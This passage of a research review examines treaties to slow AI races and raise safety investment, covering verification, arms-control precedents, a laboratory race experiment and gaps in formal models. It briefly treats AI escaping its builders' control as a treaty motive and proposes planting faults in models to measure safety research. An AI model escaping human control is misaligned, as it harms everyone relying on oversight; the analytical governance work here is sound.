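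| International monopoly | Joint laboratory with a ban on others | Easier to monitor than limits on many projects | Concentrates power in one body |
| Dominance by one country or company | None | Could arise without an agreement | Nothing restrains the winner |

They conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the first three options is most feasible, and that a future system may combine several of them.

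Their most important finding for a treaty on safety investment is the lack of a clear historical example of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention looks like one, but British analysts thought at the time that germ weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of hydrogen bombs. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after both superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look viable.

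The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a better precedent for inspection, but it also left both sides with substitutes for what they gave up. It eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles, while both sides kept missiles they could launch from aircraft and submarines. Advanced AI has no such substitute. This is strong evidence that a speed limit would be hard to negotiate, but weaker evidence that one is impossible, because none of these weapons threatened to escape the control of the country that built it. Governments that took that danger seriously would have a reason for restraint that the parties to earlier treaties lacked.

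The review also sets out five matters to settle before adopting any system of verification:

- how long it would take to discover a violation
- how long a violator would need to break out
- whether other states could stop it in the time between
- whether a major power would be worse off than before if the system collapsed
- how to get from the present situation to the proposed one.

Gan's response window covers most of the first three, but the formal models cover much less of the last two. As the review points out, limits could make a collapse more dangerous by keeping rivals close together. Without limits, one project might get so far ahead that the others would have no reason to cut corners on safety.

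The review mainly judges whether powerful states would accept each form, and doesn't estimate how much safer any of them would make AI. The forms could also build on each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents four institutions as successive steps, from national regulation through an inspection agency and an agreement on chips to a joint project led by the United States and its allies. On that view, a term is valuable partly because it helps make the next one possible. Chip tracking, for example, may do little for safety by itself, but almost every limit on training would need it.

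### How people behave in a laboratory race

Most of the evidence so far comes from calculations about what rational rivals would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, almost all in pairs. Each participant played a company racing one competitor. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately.

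The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback depended on how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

The payoffs make unsafe development tempting even when the risk is high. The table shows how often participants chose it from the second round on, and what the rules imply for a race of the expected length, nine rounds.

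| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices | Expected payoff if both are always safe | If both are always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a rival that is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones. But a player whose rival is always safe can win the whole prize with a single unsafe choice, at little risk. This may help explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that it would. Their other prediction, that people who like gambling would choose unsafe development more often, also failed.

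The remaining findings are less reliable because they come from looking for patterns afterwards. The clearest is that participants copied their rivals. If the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the odds that a participant would choose it were about 2.4 times as high in one analysis and 1.8 times as high in a fuller one.

The result in the title is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in a version that excluded players' first choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, being ahead was not associated with more caution.

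The copying gives some support to monitoring, since a party that can see its rival being careful may be more willing to be careful too. But visibility without any agreement or penalty was evidently not enough, since participants could see each other's choices after every round and more than half of the choices were still unsafe.

The experiment also leaves out the central problem of a treaty, which is that a catastrophe would harm careful players as well as those who cut corners. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had cut corners. The stakes were a few pounds, and the players were members of the public, not governments or companies.

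Fernández Domingos and Han propose further experiments on transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. A version of their race could compare treaty terms. One group could promise to choose safe development in most rounds, with a known chance that a referee would expose cheating. Another could agree to give the loser a quarter of the prize, and a third group could do both. A setback should wipe out both players' earnings, and some pairs should start with one player ahead. The results would show whether the terms support each other in practice as they do in the worked example, though not how Washington or Beijing would behave.

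### What treaty records and negotiation exercises could add

Past treaties show how real governments behave when the stakes are high. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, concludes that an AI agreement will need strong verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, which allowed violations and undermined later efforts to strengthen the convention. The START treaties contain provisions that a US–China agreement could draw on.

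This is plausible, but a simple comparison can't separate the effect of inspection from other differences between treaties. Governments accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections partly because they did not consider violations a critical threat. They spent years negotiating inspections for long-range missiles because those weapons mattered far more. States also tend to sign treaties they already expect to keep, so a good compliance record may be weak evidence that the terms had an effect.

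A better study would look at one treaty whose terms changed. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, and the IAEA later gained wider powers under an additional protocol. Countries adopted the protocol at different times, so researchers could compare the same countries before and after adoption. Even then, countries with nothing to hide may have adopted it first, which could bias the comparison.

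The choice of precedent also depends on the agreement term. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view that the Chemical Weapons Convention is a strong analogy for governing computing power, because it controls the ingredients of a weapon. The paper also notes that the system for controlling nuclear weapons took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Precedents that succeeded slowly are not very reassuring if AI leaves much less time to build a similar system.

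Negotiation exercises could test terms that no treaty has contained. Former officials, company executives and technical experts from several countries could play the parties, receive different packages of terms, and decide which to sign and whether to cheat. Organisers could change one term at a time, for example by giving China a veto in one session and a share of profits in another. They could also ask participants privately to rank a rival's safe victory, a shared pause and a catastrophe, which would give a rough measure of enmity.

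Researchers have already used simulation games to study AI races. Fernández Domingos and Han cite a 2025 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues that drew strategic lessons from such games. Players do not lose a real election or war if they choose badly, so they may be too willing to take risks or to compromise. The games are probably better at revealing objections and loopholes than at predicting whether a government would sign.

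### The missing analysis

Each of the main formal models leaves out something that a comparison of treaty terms would need.

| Model | Projects choose how careful to be | A party can break or leave an agreement | More than two parties | The situation changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bova and colleagues (windfall clause) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
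| Han and colleagues (rewards and punishment) | Yes | No | Only in pairs | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gan's agreement game | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The most useful addition would be a model in which projects decide how much to spend on safety during an agreement they could secretly break. Without such a model, nobody can say whether a pause would lead to more safety research or each project would wait for the others to do it.

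#### More parties

A treaty between two governments would also have to work for the companies inside each country and for projects elsewhere. Gan does not model governments and their companies making decisions together. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most are far from the frontier, but Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious project may determine the outcome. A model with more actors could show how many projects a treaty must include and which could block it.

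#### Packages and the order of terms

The ten terms in the first table make 45 pairs, and a real treaty would combine more than two terms. Some terms reinforce each other, as lower enmity and a safety floor do in the worked example, but others conflict. For example, safety research that also makes a race less dangerous can weaken a pause, because the parties have less to fear if the pause collapses.

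The order in which terms take effect may matter as much as which terms are combined. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether countries could agree early to avoid secret projects, for example by banning data centres on submarines or in bunkers. It also asks how they might move from deterring each other with threats of sabotage to a coordinated "Off Switch" for dangerous AI development. An early ban on hidden data centres would require little sacrifice today and make later limits easier to verify, but no one has formally modelled how much time it would gain.

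#### Renewal and investment

Gan's game covers one round of decisions, so it cannot show how much the prospect of renewing or renegotiating an agreement would discourage cheating.

In Gan's model, the supply of chips also grows at a fixed rate, whatever the countries agree. In reality, a long pause might discourage companies from buying chips they could not use for capability research, and the time available to respond to cheating would then shrink more slowly. But a government preparing to break the agreement might buy more chips. A model that let each side choose how much to invest in chips could show which effect is larger, and whether a treaty needs a separate limit on new chips.

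#### What safety research achieves

The largest gap in the evidence is probably how much safety research reduces danger. Gan set this rate in the simulation so that one version of the model would match the AI Futures Project's estimate for safety cases, rather than basing it on observation. If safety research achieves much less than Gan assumed, a spending floor could burden careful projects for little benefit, but even a short pause could be worth the cost of inspections if the research achieves much more.

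Researchers could measure part of this return by planting faults in a model, giving copies to several teams with different amounts of staff and computing power, and counting the faults each team found and fixed. They could then repeat the test with a more capable model to see whether teams with the same resources still fixed as many. The results would cover only faults that the researchers knew how to plant, which may be easier to find than those that would cause a catastrophe.
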